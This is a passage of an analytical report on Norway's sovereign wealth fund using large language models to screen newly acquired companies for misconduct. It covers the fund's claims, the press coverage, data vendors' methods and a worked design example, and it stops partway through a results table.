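# How Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses AI to find risky companies early

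## The fund and what it reported in February 2026

The Government Pension Fund Global, also known as the Oil Fund, is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments and the largest fund of its kind in the world. The fund invests Norway's oil and gas income in international shares, bonds, real estate and renewable energy, a plan that Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024* calls simple. The aim is to build wealth for future generations of Norwegians.

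The finance ministry is formally responsible for the fund and writes the mandate for managing it. Norges Bank, the central bank, carries out that mandate through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). According to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025*, its task is to earn the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk.

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). At the end of 2025 it was worth 21,268 billion, or about $2.2 trillion, with 71.3 percent of that in shares. Norges Bank Investment Management counted 7,201 listed companies in the portfolio at the end of 2025, down from 8,659 a year earlier, mainly because the index the fund follows had changed. The number was still above 7,100 in October 2026, according to Boursorama's *26 milliards d'euros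 envolés* (2026). The fund owns an average of 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, and at the end of 2025 it owned more than 5 percent of only 68 of them. An owner of that size can vote, ask to meet the board, and sell its shares without the company's agreement, but it cannot give the company orders.

The fund has a small staff for the number of companies it owns. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) had 678 employees at the end of 2025, more than 300 of whom contributed to IT development, according to its *Strategy 25 close out report*. It had 748 companies under what it calls internal coverage, about a tenth of those it owned. External managers, who run 5 percent of the fund, follow some of the others, mostly smaller companies and those in emerging markets.

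The fund owns so many companies because NBIM keeps it close to a benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds that the finance ministry sets and uses to measure the fund's results. The equity part of the benchmark contained 7,397 companies at the end of 2025. It is based on the FTSE Global All Cap, a commercial index of large and small companies around the world. Four times a year the index provider announces which companies will enter and leave, and NBIM buys most of the newcomers. NBIM checks them first, but it usually buys a company because it has joined the index, so nobody there needs to have picked it out as a good business.

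NBIM may depart from the index within limits. The main limit is on tracking error, a measure of how far the fund's return may stray from the index under normal market conditions. The ceiling is 1.25 percentage points. At that level, on the usual statistical reading, the fund's return should fall within 1.25 points of the index's in about two years out of three. NBIM was using 0.37 points at the end of 2025, so it had plenty of room to drop companies it did not want to hold. The ministry reviewed the limits in its 2026 white paper and kept them, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*.

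### Why misconduct matters to a shareholder

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so misconduct hurts shareholders when it reduces those profits, or when other investors learn of it and pay less for the share. Fraud hurts them most directly, because if the accounts overstate earnings or hide debts, the buyer has paid too much, and the price drops when investors find out. Corruption can lead to fines, prosecutions and cancelled contracts. A company that relies on forced labour may lose export markets and customers, and part of its profit depends on underpaying its workers.

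Patrick Du Plessis, NBIM's global head of risk monitoring, made the same financial argument in the 2025 report, saying that companies with poor governance may run into regulatory trouble that reduces their profitability. NBIM also treats some scandals as evidence about management, since one incident can point to a wider failure to control risk.

The report gives the example of a small producer of agricultural commodities that entered the benchmark index in 2024. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) found signs of fraudulent financial reporting, tax evasion and money laundering at the company, along with heavy debt and unpaid suppliers. It decided not to buy, and by its own calculation that decision earned 52 million kroner relative to the market in 2025. The case shows why an investor would want to know about such problems early, but it is not evidence that the AI tools described below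 work. NBIM made the decision during its ordinary check of index newcomers, and the company joined the index the year before the new AI screen started.

### The claim, clause by clause

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to read, classify and summarise documents in many languages, and it can also look for them if connected to a search tool. LLMs appeal to investors mostly because they can go through local news about hundreds of unfamiliar companies far faster than a team of analysts could. However, they can also misread a source or confuse two companies with similar names.

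NBIM published its responsible investment report for 2025 on 26 February 2026. In a short passage on risk monitoring, it wrote that in 2025 it had deployed LLMs to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio. This check, the entry screen for short, searches a wide range of public information, and each day NBIM receives risk assessments of the previous day's investments. NBIM's claims about the screen take up only four sentences.

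The AI tools flag companies "within 24 hours of our investment", so the fund is already a shareholder by the time anyone at NBIM reads the flag. To avoid a loss, it has to sell the shares and pay the trading costs. The 24 hours are counted from the purchase rather than from the misconduct or the first news of it, so a flag could arrive within the 24 hours even if a local newspaper had printed the allegation two years before the fund bought the shares. The deadline does not apply to the sale, and NBIM gives no figure for the time between a flag and a sale.

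The tools find "potential links to, for example, forced labour, corruption or fraud". Someone still has to establish whether a flagged company did anything wrong. The three topics are only examples, and NBIM does not give the full list. Its statement also covers only new companies in the equity portfolio. The entry screen therefore does not cover a company that the fund has owned since, say, 2015, or a borrower whose bonds the fund holds without owning its shares.

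NBIM wrote that the information its tools find often "has not been captured in international media coverage or data vendor alerts". (Data vendors sell investors ratings and alerts on other companies' conduct.) "Often" implies that in some cases the international press or a vendor already had the story, and the statement doesn't rule out coverage in the local press. NBIM added that the tools are most valuable for smaller companies in emerging markets, where the only coverage may be in small outlets writing in local languages. In those cases, the LLM finds a story that a journalist has already reported. This gives the fund an advantage over investors who read only English-language news and vendor alerts, but it is a smaller advantage than finding stories before the media does, and it depends on local reporting.

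NBIM says, "We always review the information before we make an investment or risk decision," so the LLM does not sell anything by itself. NBIM does not say who does the reviewing, how long it takes, or how often reviewers reject what the tools send them.

In the last sentence, which made the news, NBIM reports that "in multiple instances" it identified and sold such investments "before the broader market reacted to the risks, avoiding potential losses". "Multiple" could mean any number above one. It is also unclear whether the market did react later. If it did, the share price presumably fell and the fund avoided a real loss, which makes "potential" an odd word to use. If the price never fell, the fund sold ahead of a reaction that had not come. NBIM may have both kinds of case in mind. The sentence also covers only the sales that went well, and doesn't include how many other flagged companies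 the fund sold whose shares then kept rising.

### What NBIM left out

NBIM did not name the companies or say how many there were. It gave no figure for the losses avoided and no error rates for false alarms (flags on companies that do not have the alleged problem) or for bad companies the tools missed. It also did not report how many companies the tools screened or how many they flagged.

Based on other figures NBIM has published, its entry screen probably handled hundreds of companies in 2025, not thousands. NBIM analysed 423 companies that year in its check of index newcomers. The fund also took part in 100 initial public offerings, in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time, according to NBIM's separate annual report on the fund. The estimate is rough because the two groups may overlap and not every company in the first ended up in the portfolio.

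The number of sales is harder to pin down. NBIM published a table of the companies that it decided in 2025 to sell or not to buy because of sustainability risks. The total is 58, and it divides fully among four monitoring processes:

| Monitoring process | Companies analysed | Sold or not bought |
|---|---|---|
| Check of companies entering the index | 423 | 17 |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 |
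| Daily news monitoring | 200 | 18 |
| Studies of particular markets and sectors | 281 | 22 |

The table has no row for the entry screen. NBIM may have counted the sales prompted by the screen in one of the four rows, most plausibly daily monitoring, or left them out because a portfolio manager sold the shares in the ordinary way. The "multiple instances" number at most a few dozen, and possibly only a handful, if NBIM counted them, but there is no upper bound if it left them out.

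The savings from any single sale are probably small by the fund's standards. Its shareholdings were worth 15,173 billion kroner at the end of 2025, an average of about 2.1 billion per company, or one ten-thousandth of the fund. Holdings in small emerging-market companies will mostly be well below that average. Even if one of these companies became worthless the day after NBIM sold its shares, the avoided loss would be hard to see in the fund's return. The screen may still be worth running if it is cheap and the small savings add up, but NBIM has not published the figures needed to check this.

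NBIM has a fair reason to withhold the names. A flag is an allegation that may prove false, and a small company's share price could fall sharply if a $2 trillion investor publicly linked it to forced labour. But that does not explain why the totals are missing. NBIM calculated its gain on the commodity producer to the nearest million kroner without naming the company, and it could do the same for companies it sold after a flag. The report also offers little outside assurance on this point. It mentions an external auditor only in connection with the responsible investment information in Norges Bank's annual report.

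### How the press retold it

Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* appeared the same day (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), and outlets including the Irish broadcaster RTÉ and the radio station WDEZ carried it. The story stays close to NBIM's text and correctly reports that the fund screens companies on the day they enter the equity portfolio. However, the version on RTÉ's site omits the sentence about review and puts the quotation about early sales directly after the one about flags within 24 hours, so a reader could easily think that the fund sells companies the AI flags without reviewing them first.

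The trade magazine CIO kept the sentence about review but described broader screening than NBIM did. *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* reports that the fund uses LLMs to screen "all of its investments". NBIM claimed this only for shares, and only on the first day. Bonds alone make up more than a quarter of the fund. CIO also wrote that the tools flag companies that might violate the fund's ethics policies, but NBIM presented the flags as a matter of financial risk. The fund's ethical guidelines are a separate set of rules, on which an expert committee delivered its proposals in October 2026, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

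The broadest version came from the business site TradeArabia, which was relaying a story from Impact Newswire. *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches* says the fund has deployed Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to scan more than 7,000 companies for links to forced labour, corruption and fraud. That figure is roughly the number of companies in the fund's whole portfolio, not just its new investments. Further down, the article describes the first-day screen correctly.

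The mistake is understandable, because NBIM uses AI well beyond the entry screen. Elsewhere in the report, NBIM described using it to extract sustainability data from the disclosures of thousands of companies, to help find holdings that operate in war zones, and to analyse the notes from 32,000 company meetings. TradeArabia also carried a spokesperson's statement that the team monitoring ESG risk had worked with Claude daily since November 2024 and found it important "across the portfolio". So NBIM's analysts probably use an LLM when they look into companies that the fund has held for years. But asking Claude about one company is different from automatically checking every company, which NBIM has described doing only on the day a company enters the fund.

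## Watching thousands of companies: regular reviews, news alerts and data vendors

Before NBIM deployed the entry screen, it was already checking the fund's companies for misconduct through four monitoring processes, all of which still run. A flag from the AI tools helps NBIM only if these processes would have found the company later or missed it.

### The four monitoring processes

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) first checks companies before the fund owns any of their shares. The index provider FTSE gives four weeks' notice of the companies joining its index, and NBIM's risk and investment teams use that time to assess the companies' business models. NBIM calls this pre-screening and has done it for every company FTSE has added since 2021. In 2024, NBIM pre-screened 533 companies and found that 123 had high exposure to sustainability risks, broadly the social and environmental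 problems that could lower a company's value if the company handles them badly. It put 70 on a list for ongoing monitoring and decided to sell or stay out of 27.

NBIM first estimates a company's risk with a model based on its main market and sector. This is a sensible way to narrow a long list, but two garment makers in the same country will presumably start with similar estimates, even if only one mistreats its workers. Telling them apart requires information about the companies themselves.

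Every quarter, NBIM also screens all the companies in the portfolio and the benchmark index. Its measures depend on the numerical data available from outside providers, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sustainability due diligence*. If the fund's stake in a company passes 5 percent during the year, NBIM assesses that company in more detail. The quarterly review rarely leads to a sale. In 2024, NBIM identified 265 companies with high exposure to sustainability risks. It kept monitoring 218 of them, held talks with 43, and sold or stayed out of four.

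The third process is daily news monitoring. NBIM follows news about companies in the portfolio and the index, including reports of environmental accidents, labour disputes, corruption charges, consumer lawsuits and government investigations. The finance ministry appoints an independent Council on Ethics to assess companies against the fund's ethical guidelines. The Council does its own news monitoring, according to its *Work under the various criteria*, so NBIM can also learn of a case from the Council.

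Finally, NBIM studies markets and sectors where it expects trouble. It calls these studies thematic assessments, and in 2024 the themes included human rights, tax and poor water management. In 2025 these studies led to more decisions to sell or not to invest than any other process.

| Monitoring process | Companies analysed, 2025 | Sold or not bought, 2025 | Rate, 2025 | Sold or not bought, 2024 |
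|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of companies entering the index | 423 | 17 | 4.0% | 27 |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Daily news monitoring | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 12 |
| Studies of particular markets and sectors | 281 | 22 | 7.8% | 6 |

Companies get into the four counts in different ways, so these rates don't show that daily monitoring works sixty times better than quarterly monitoring. The 423 newcomers appear to be all the companies due to join the index, good and bad. A company presumably gets into the daily count only after somebody has reported something bad about it, and into the fourth count because its market or sector already worried NBIM, so both groups should contain more companies worth selling. The quarterly figure is harder to interpret. That screen covers the whole portfolio, so the 695 must be a smaller group that NBIM looked at more closely. Many of them may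 be large, familiar companies with known problems that NBIM prefers to discuss with their boards.

The same company may also be counted in more than one row. In 2024, daily monitoring identified 111 companies with high exposure, and NBIM passed 90 of them on to other internal processes, where it may have counted them again. The four rows for 2025 add up to 1,599 companies analysed, but the number of different companies could be much lower. The rates also do not measure accuracy, because a sale shows only that NBIM judged a company too risky. The table does not show how many companies later turned out to be innocent, or how many guilty ones passed.

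The table has no separate row for AI-led sales, but another figure narrows down where they could be. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) wrote that 17 of the 58 companies it divested from in 2025 had entered the benchmark index during the year, the same number as in the first row. If that is right, the other 41 were not new to the index. Any AI-led sale of an index newcomer must then be in the first row or missing from the table, while the sale of a company that the fund bought outside the index could be under daily monitoring. Daily monitoring did lead to more sales in 2025 than in 2024, which would fit. But sales from the market and sector studies rose much more, and NBIM does not connect either increase with the entry screen.

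### How data vendors find controversies

The fund invests in 68 countries, and NBIM's staff can't read the local press in all of them. NBIM therefore combines outside data with news, company reports and information from people affected by the companies' activities. It refers to its data vendors only in general terms, but three large vendors, RepRisk, MSCI and Sustainalytics, have published their methods.

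RepRisk starts from the news rather than a fixed list of companies. Every day its software collects more than 2.5 million documents from over 150,000 public sources, including newspapers, regulators, blogs and social media. It removes duplicates and groups related items, which leaves about 150,000 documents. Machine-learning models then pick out the ones that report misconduct and tag the companies involved. According to RepRisk, more than 150 analysts review the results and write a short summary of each incident in English. A senior analyst must approve each incident before it goes to clients. RepRisk excludes what companies publish about themselves because it considers them unreliable sources on their own risks, but it doesn't verify the allegations it collects.

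RepRisk's analysts grade each incident on its severity, the reach of the source, and whether this kind of problem is new for the company in that place. The grades feed into an index from 0 to 100. Local media count as limited reach, so an allegation in a provincial newspaper should raise a company's score less than the same allegation in a global one. The index partly offsets this by reacting more strongly to companies with little past exposure, which would include many small ones.

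MSCI, which also sells share indexes, covers a defined set of companies. It bases its scores on allegations from public sources that it or a contractor has vetted, but it doesn't fact-check the allegations themselves (MSCI, 2026). It judges how severe a case is by the type and scale of the harm, then adjusts for whether the company is directly involved and whether the case is still open. The lowest score, 0, is the worst.

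MSCI's score for a case depends partly on how much detail journalists can get. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company is keeping workers in slavery at its own factory. MSCI treats enslavement as very serious harm. If the report describes more than a thousand victims, MSCI rates the case very severe and scores it 0 while it remains open. If the report gives no numbers and the problem looks local, MSCI treats the scale as low, rates the case moderate and scores it 4. A cover-up, or victims from an especially vulnerable group, would raise the severity of the moderate case by one level and lower its score to 1.

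MSCI's scale is also poorly suited to an investor mainly worried about losing money. MSCI does not aim to measure financial importance directly, although it assesses some governance cases by their cost to the company. Misconduct that affects only shareholders counts as low in scale, so under the general rules it would normally be rated moderate at most. A fraud that wiped out a small company's shareholders could therefore get a milder score than the pollution of a river.

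Sustainalytics, owned by the financial data firm Morningstar, picks up more than 1,500 incidents a month from over 70,000 sources, according to its *Controversies Research*. Its analysts look for new incidents daily and rate them from category 1 to category 5, the worst. *Controversy Ratings Research* (2025) explains that for the two worst categories, analysts need at least two reputable sources from the past three years. At least one must be a major international or national news outlet, a leading international campaign group, a court or regulatory document, or the company's own reporting. A quality control committee reviews the rating, and Sustainalytics emails the company so it can provide more information.

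These steps protect companies from careless accusations, but they take time. Because of them, a story that has appeared only in local newspapers cannot lead to a category 4 or 5 rating, the two worst, however grave the allegation. An investor who waits for one of those alerts will often have to wait until the national press covers the story.

### Where vendor coverage is thin

Language is one limit. RepRisk's list of 30 languages includes neither Bengali nor Urdu, the main languages of the press in Bangladesh and Pakistan, and it marks Vietnamese as "coming soon". Bangladesh, Pakistan and Vietnam are all large garment exporters. The gap may be closing, since a RepRisk brochure for asset managers and owners gives the number of languages as 80. Even so, adding a language doesn't help much if few journalists write about a company in it.

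The best evidence of uneven coverage comes from research by Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud, which the asset manager Mirova summarises in *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors*. Companies with headquarters in English-speaking countries were five times as likely as the average company to appear in controversy data, and those in French-speaking countries were three times as likely. The researchers blame the vendors' reliance on a narrow set of media sources, and they consider the data reasonably reliable only for large companies based in France, Britain or the United States. A count of reported controversies doesn't show how many scandals the vendors missed elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that companies in English-speaking countries behave five times worse than average. An investor who treats a lack of reported controversies as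 a sign of safety will underestimate the risk at companies in countries with little press coverage.

Sustainalytics deliberately does not rate incidents that arise from disputes over bordering territory, because it considers the available information too partisan and hard to verify. Its *Controversy Ratings Methodology* (2024) lists Kashmir, Western Sahara and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict area among its examples. Sustainalytics still covers human rights issues unconnected to such disputes.

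Data vendors often disagree about which companies have a problem, which limits the benefit of using two. Aviva Investors (2021) compared the controversy data of MSCI and ISS, another large vendor, and found only seven companies that both had flagged, including Shell. It attributed the small overlap to the two vendors measuring different things. MSCI changed its scoring in 2022, so the overlap may be different today.

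*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied the disagreement more systematically, using ESG ratings from six agencies. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. The paper attributed 56 percent of the divergence to agencies measuring the same quality in different ways, 38 percent to agencies covering different qualities, and 6 percent to agencies weighting those qualities differently. These were overall ratings, which also reward good policies and disclosure, so the result applies only indirectly to misconduct alerts. Still, it suggests that an investor can't remove most of the disagreement by reweighting the vendors' scores, and would have to go back to the underlying facts.

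The data vendors use AI too. RepRisk's brochure mentions LLMs and AI agents among its tools, and an episode of MSCI's *Sustainability Now* describes assessing tens of thousands of news stories with the help of AI. If the vendors' models get better at finding stories in small local outlets, NBIM's screen will find less that the vendors have missed.

### How a company enters the portfolio

Most companies probably enter the portfolio through the index, after FTSE gives four weeks' notice and NBIM pre-screens them. NBIM may not get the same warning about companies that enter by other routes.

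The fund can buy shares in an initial public offering, when the company may not be in the index yet and has no record as a listed company. A vendor may still have information about it, since about 93 percent of the companies in RepRisk's data are unlisted. NBIM's portfolio managers can also buy shares outside the index, within the limit on tracking error. The fund may also receive shares in a new company when a company it already owns splits off a division and distributes the shares to existing shareholders. NBIM sometimes lifts its own bans too. In 2025 it reversed 14 earlier divestments, which made those companies available to its portfolio managers again.

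External managers are probably the most important route for the entry screen. They managed 1,062 billion kroner of the fund at the end of 2025, up from 982 billion a year earlier, and NBIM hires them for their knowledge of emerging markets and smaller companies. NBIM checks once a year how they take governance and sustainability into account, and has found that they consider both when they choose and monitor shares. But this review covers the managers, not every company they buy, and vendors tend to have the least information on these companies.

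NBIM already had some automatic checks at the time of purchase before it introduced the entry screen. By 2024 it was analysing earnings calls and financial statements for warning signs, which its system showed to portfolio managers when they considered a company or placed a trade. It had also built a tool to track senior people from companies with major fraud concerns and flag any who had moved to other companies in the portfolio. These checks are useful against accounting fraud but less likely to find forced labour, since a company is unlikely to mention it on an earnings call.

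A first-day check could catch an old incident that later checks might miss. In an invented example, an external manager buys shares in a small textile company the week after a quarterly review. Three years earlier, a local newspaper accused the company of using forced labour, and nobody has written about it since. Daily monitoring is designed to find new incidents, so it would probably find nothing. The next quarterly review would be almost three months away, and by then the vendors' scores might no longer reflect the accusation. RepRisk's index falls to zero within two years if no new incident appears, and Sustainalytics usually archives an incident after three years without an update. A search on the first day could still find the article if it is online and the search goes back far enough.

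When a company joins the index, the first-day check comes a few weeks after NBIM decided that the company was acceptable. A correct flag would mean that pre-screening had missed something or that the news had broken between the two checks.

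## Running the AI screen on the day a company is bought

NBIM has published the order of the steps in its entry screen but few of the choices behind them, so anyone building a similar screen would have to make those choices themselves.

| Step | What NBIM has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| List new holdings | The screen covers every company on its first day in the equity portfolio | How it treats companies that the fund sold and bought again |
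| Scan public information | The scan goes beyond what data vendors typically cover | The sources and languages |
| Search deeper | The LLM searches further where risks appear around "key themes" | The full list of themes, the prompts (the written instructions to the LLM) and the number of searches |
| Summarise | The LLM writes summaries that give context | The format, and whether each claim has a link and a date |
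| Deliver | NBIM receives daily risk assessments of the previous day's investments | How serious an allegation must be to cause a flag |
| Review | NBIM always reviews the information before it makes a decision | Who reviews it, and how |

NBIM has not published test results for any of these steps.

### How NBIM built up to the screen

NBIM began pre-screening companies new to the index in June 2021. Later that year its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told reporters it had assessed 442 companies and decided not to invest in nine. The pensions magazine IPE quoted him as saying the idea was "to keep the rotten apples out of the basket".

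The ESG risk team then began using Claude daily in November 2024. *全球最大主权财富基金* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huanqiu, cites CNBC and other foreign media and gives the same date as TradeArabia. NBIM has not said which month in 2025 the entry screen started, so the team may have had between a few weeks and a year of experience with Claude by then.

It is not certain that the entry screen runs on Claude. NBIM compared several LLMs on financial tasks, with people involved in the evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, according to Anthropic's marketing page *NBIM accelerates sovereign wealth management with enterprise-wide AI transformation*. The tasks mentioned there include risk analysis and commodities arbitrage, but not searching for misconduct. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the comparison can't explain why the risk team chose Claude the year before. NBIM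 also gave all its staff access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on the evening of its release in August 2025, according to *Attacking on all sides* on the investor site Top1000funds. A builder should expect to change models often too, and keep a set of old cases to rerun after each change.

NBIM extended its use of AI to other risks while the screen was running. Its October 2025 climate plan included using AI to "extract signals from company dialogues", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025). In 2026 NBIM staff began to describe monitoring on a larger scale than the first-day screen. They told a seminar on AI that employees used AI tools to monitor the fund's 7,000 companies for ESG and financial risk, and that the tools still made errors, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). The seminar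 was probably on 24 March, the date in doi.dk's *Norwegian oil fund will let AI make investment decisions in the future* (2026).

In June, Oscar Hjelde, an AI engineer at NBIM, gave a talk in Singapore about what his colleagues call the "bad apples project". *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) describes it as an agentic system, meaning that the AI carries out a series of steps, such as searches, by itself. NBIM designed it to screen all 7,000 companies for problems such as supply-chain disruption and reputational damage. The entry screen may be part of this system or an earlier version of it, but NBIM has not confirmed either. It is also unclear how often the system checks each company.

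### Listing the new companies

An invented case shows what each step involves. On a Tuesday, one of the fund's external managers buys 1.5 percent of a small food producer on the Thai stock exchange. The company is worth $300 million, so the stake costs $4.5 million. Eight months earlier, a provincial newspaper reported in Thai that managers at a pineapple cannery were holding the passports of about 60 workers from Myanmar. Each worker had paid a broker four months' wages to get the job. The cannery belongs to a subsidiary of the food producer. No other outlet reported the story, and no data vendor issued an alert.

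On Tuesday night the system compares the fund's holdings with the previous day's and finds the producer. This works only if the external manager's trades reach NBIM the same day. The builder also has to define "new", and it is safer to include companies that the fund sold and later bought back. Skipping every company the system has checked before is the simplest way to save money, but if the fund sold a company in 2023 and bought it back in 2026, the system would miss three years of news.

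If about 500 companies enter the portfolio in a year, the average is two per working day, and the number is manageable on most days. But index newcomers arrive in four batches, and the 423 that NBIM analysed in 2025 come to an average of just over 100 per batch. The system and its reviewers must be able to handle that many within a day or so. NBIM knows about these companies four weeks ahead, so a builder in its position could run the same searches before the purchase, when avoiding a bad company doesn't require selling anything. NBIM does not say whether it uses LLMs at that stage.

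Searching for a company the day after buying it also carries a small risk of revealing the purchase, because an outside search service would see the company's name while the fund may still be buying shares. A builder can reduce this risk by mixing searches for new companies with routine searches for companies the fund already owns.

### Choosing sources and languages

Hjelde's system draws on vendor data, news, government filings and local media in several languages, according to King. If the entry screen uses similar sources, each would help in a different way. Local newspapers are often the first to report an allegation. Government filings tend to come later but can confirm it, for instance by recording a fine. Vendor data is easy to use because it is already sorted by company, but it has gaps.

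The cheapest way to reach local newspapers is an ordinary web search. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a search-based system built for banks, which have to check whether the news links their customers to financial crime. The system searches Google for a person's name, downloads the top ten results and splits the pages into short overlapping passages. For each page, it selects the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to an LLM, which answers with a score from 0 to 1 and a written reason.

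Ten results would probably not be enough for the food producer, because share-price pages, product listings and its own press releases could easily fill them. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses any article that the search engine has not indexed or does not rank highly. They also say that search engine optimisation, which companies use to push chosen pages up the rankings, affects what the system finds. A company with a good publicity department could therefore look less risky than it is. Adding words such as "passport" or "labour inspection" to the company's name would help, and so would searching local newspapers' websites directly.

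The alternative is to pay for a news archive, which gives each article a reliable date and returns the same articles if the builder repeats a search later. However, it contains only the outlets its supplier has chosen, which may not include a provincial Thai newspaper. For small companies in emerging markets, a web search supplemented by an archive is probably the best choice.

Language matters even more in this case. The system of Chernakov and colleagues covers only English-language sources, so it would not find the Thai article however well it ranked its results. A developer can either translate the search terms into Thai and have an LLM read the articles in Thai, or translate a large stock of foreign news into English and search that. Translating the search terms is cheaper, and it avoids searching text in which machine translation has garbled the names. Translating the news in advance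 makes sense only for a very large number of searches.

The builder then has to choose the languages for each company. The obvious first choice is the language of the country where it has its headquarters, followed by those of the countries where it has factories. For the food producer, Burmese would be worth adding because journalists from Myanmar may write about workers from Myanmar. *Securing the Future*, from the newsletter The Profit Elevator, reports that NBIM monitors about 9,000 companies in 16 languages, and credits Anthropic for the information. This is second-hand, and nothing shows that it applies to the entry screen. Sixteen languages would also leave out many of the local languages spoken where the fund invests.

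### Matching a story to the right company

The Thai article gives the cannery's name, in Thai script, but never mentions the food producer. The cannery's name has nothing in common with the producer's listed name, so a search for the producer alone would miss the article.

The system therefore needs a list of the names a journalist might use before it searches for news. It can take subsidiaries from the annual report and the company register, and add brands, factories and senior managers. Each name should be in both the local script and the Latin alphabet, where a Thai name can have several spellings. An LLM can draft this list quickly, but if it leaves out a subsidiary, the system will miss all the news about it, so the builder should check the drafts against official registers.

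Joint ventures make the matching harder. Norges Bank Investment Management reported that in 2025 Norges Bank's Executive Board decided it should start talks with Rio Tinto Plc, Rio Tinto Ltd and South32 about the risk of severe environmental damage at a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. The mine's operator is Mineração Rio do Norte, so a Brazilian newspaper could cover the mine for years without naming any of its three listed partners.

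The system can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a namesake's actions to the company. Chernakov and colleagues have their LLM check each page for a match, but they ask how confident it is that the page "describes a person named" so-and-so. A high score would be correct even for a page about a different person with that name. For a company, it is better to ask for specific evidence, such as a matching address, registration number, director or parent company, and to have the LLM answer "uncertain" if it finds none.

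The builder also has to decide how far down the supply chain to search. If a labour agency had employed the cannery workers, the story would still concern the food producer, because they were working in its factory. A story about one of the hundreds of farms that sell it pineapples would be a weaker reason to flag the company. Including every supplier would multiply the searches and the irrelevant results, so a reasonable compromise is to include labour agencies and the few suppliers the company depends on most.

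### Deciding when to search deeper

NBIM's system starts with a broad scan and has the LLM search deeper only where the scan finds signs of a risk related to a key theme. This saves money on companies that show no such signs, but if the scan misses the only sign of a risk, the LLM won't search further.

NBIM's record of sales suggests that an AI screen needs to cover more themes than forced labour, corruption and fraud. Of the 58 companies that NBIM decided in 2025 to sell or not to buy, it listed 19 under human rights and only two under corruption. Climate change, biodiversity and consumer interests had five each, human capital (how a company treats its workforce) had four, children's rights had two and water management had one. The remaining 15 came under "other". These numbers cover all of NBIM's monitoring, and some topics, such as whether a company burns coal, are better suited to ordinary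 data than to a news search by an LLM.

Each theme also needs search terms that match how local reporters write. In its investigations of migrant labour, the Council on Ethics found that workers had paid fees, that employers had kept their identity documents, and that workers faced long hours, no regular rest days and dangerous conditions. A reporter might describe all of this without using the term "forced labour". In the invented case, a search in Thai for "forced labour" finds nothing, while a search for the cannery's name with the word "passport" finds the article.

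Another way to decide where to search deeper is by country and industry. NBIM has had the data to do this for years. In an older article, *Norges' 1-stop shop for risk data*, Patrick Du Plessis described a tool that could set risk thresholds for combinations of countries and sectors. With such thresholds, the food producer would get a deeper search for labour abuses even if the first scan found nothing, because food processing in Thailand relies heavily on migrant workers. This would catch some cases that the first scan misses. However, searching harder in some countries also finds more problems there, which could seem to confirm that those countries are riskier. A rule aimed at poorer countries might also miss cases elsewhere, such as the company that went under observation in 2025 because of the risk of abuse of migrant workers at shipyards in Italy. A light search on every theme for every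 company, with extra searches for riskier combinations of country and industry, would avoid the worst of these problems.

Reviewers' time is harder to find than money for searches. Suppose that a thorough check costs $5 per company, a tenth of checks produce a flag, and each flag takes two hours to review. Checking 500 new companies a year would cost $2,500 and require 100 hours of review. Checking all 7,100 companies in the portfolio every quarter would cost $142,000, which is very little for a $2 trillion fund, but it would require about 5,700 hours of review a year, the work of more than three full-time analysts. Checking them all every working day would cost nearly $9 million. These prices and rates are invented, but they suggest why a fund might begin with new companies and spend generously on each one.

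For the food producer, the deeper search finds a second article in the same newspaper, published a month after the first. Labour inspectors had visited the cannery and ordered it to return the workers' passports. The subsidiary said the workers had asked it to store the passports. The article did not say whether anyone had repaid the brokers' fees.

### Deciding how serious an allegation must be

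NBIM has not published its threshold for a flag, but it says its other monitoring concentrates on companies whose potential harm is greatest in "scale, scope and irremediability". The UN's guidance on business and human rights defines these as how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how hard it would be to put right. The harm at the cannery is grave because a worker without a passport can't easily leave. It affects about 60 people, and the company could put much of it right by returning the passports and repaying the fees.

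NBIM uses the daily assessments to judge whether a risk is financially material, but the size of the harm doesn't show how much the fund could lose. A builder should therefore ask the LLM for separate estimates of harm and financial cost, because a single combined score would hide the difference. The cannery accounts for 30 percent of the food producer's sales, mostly from exports. The United States bans imports of goods made with forced labour, and foreign supermarkets may drop a supplier over it. The same abuse at a plant that accounted for 1 percent of sales would be just as bad for the workers but much less costly for shareholders.

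The results of Chernakov and colleagues show why turning several articles into one score is harder than it looks. They used three inexpensive LLMs, which newer models have since overtaken, to test their system on four groups of people. Scores range from 0 (no sign of risk) to 1.

| Group | Average score, depending on the LLM |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer science researchers | 0.015–0.029 |
| People who hold or have held prominent public office | 0.063–0.087 |
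| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730–0.863 |

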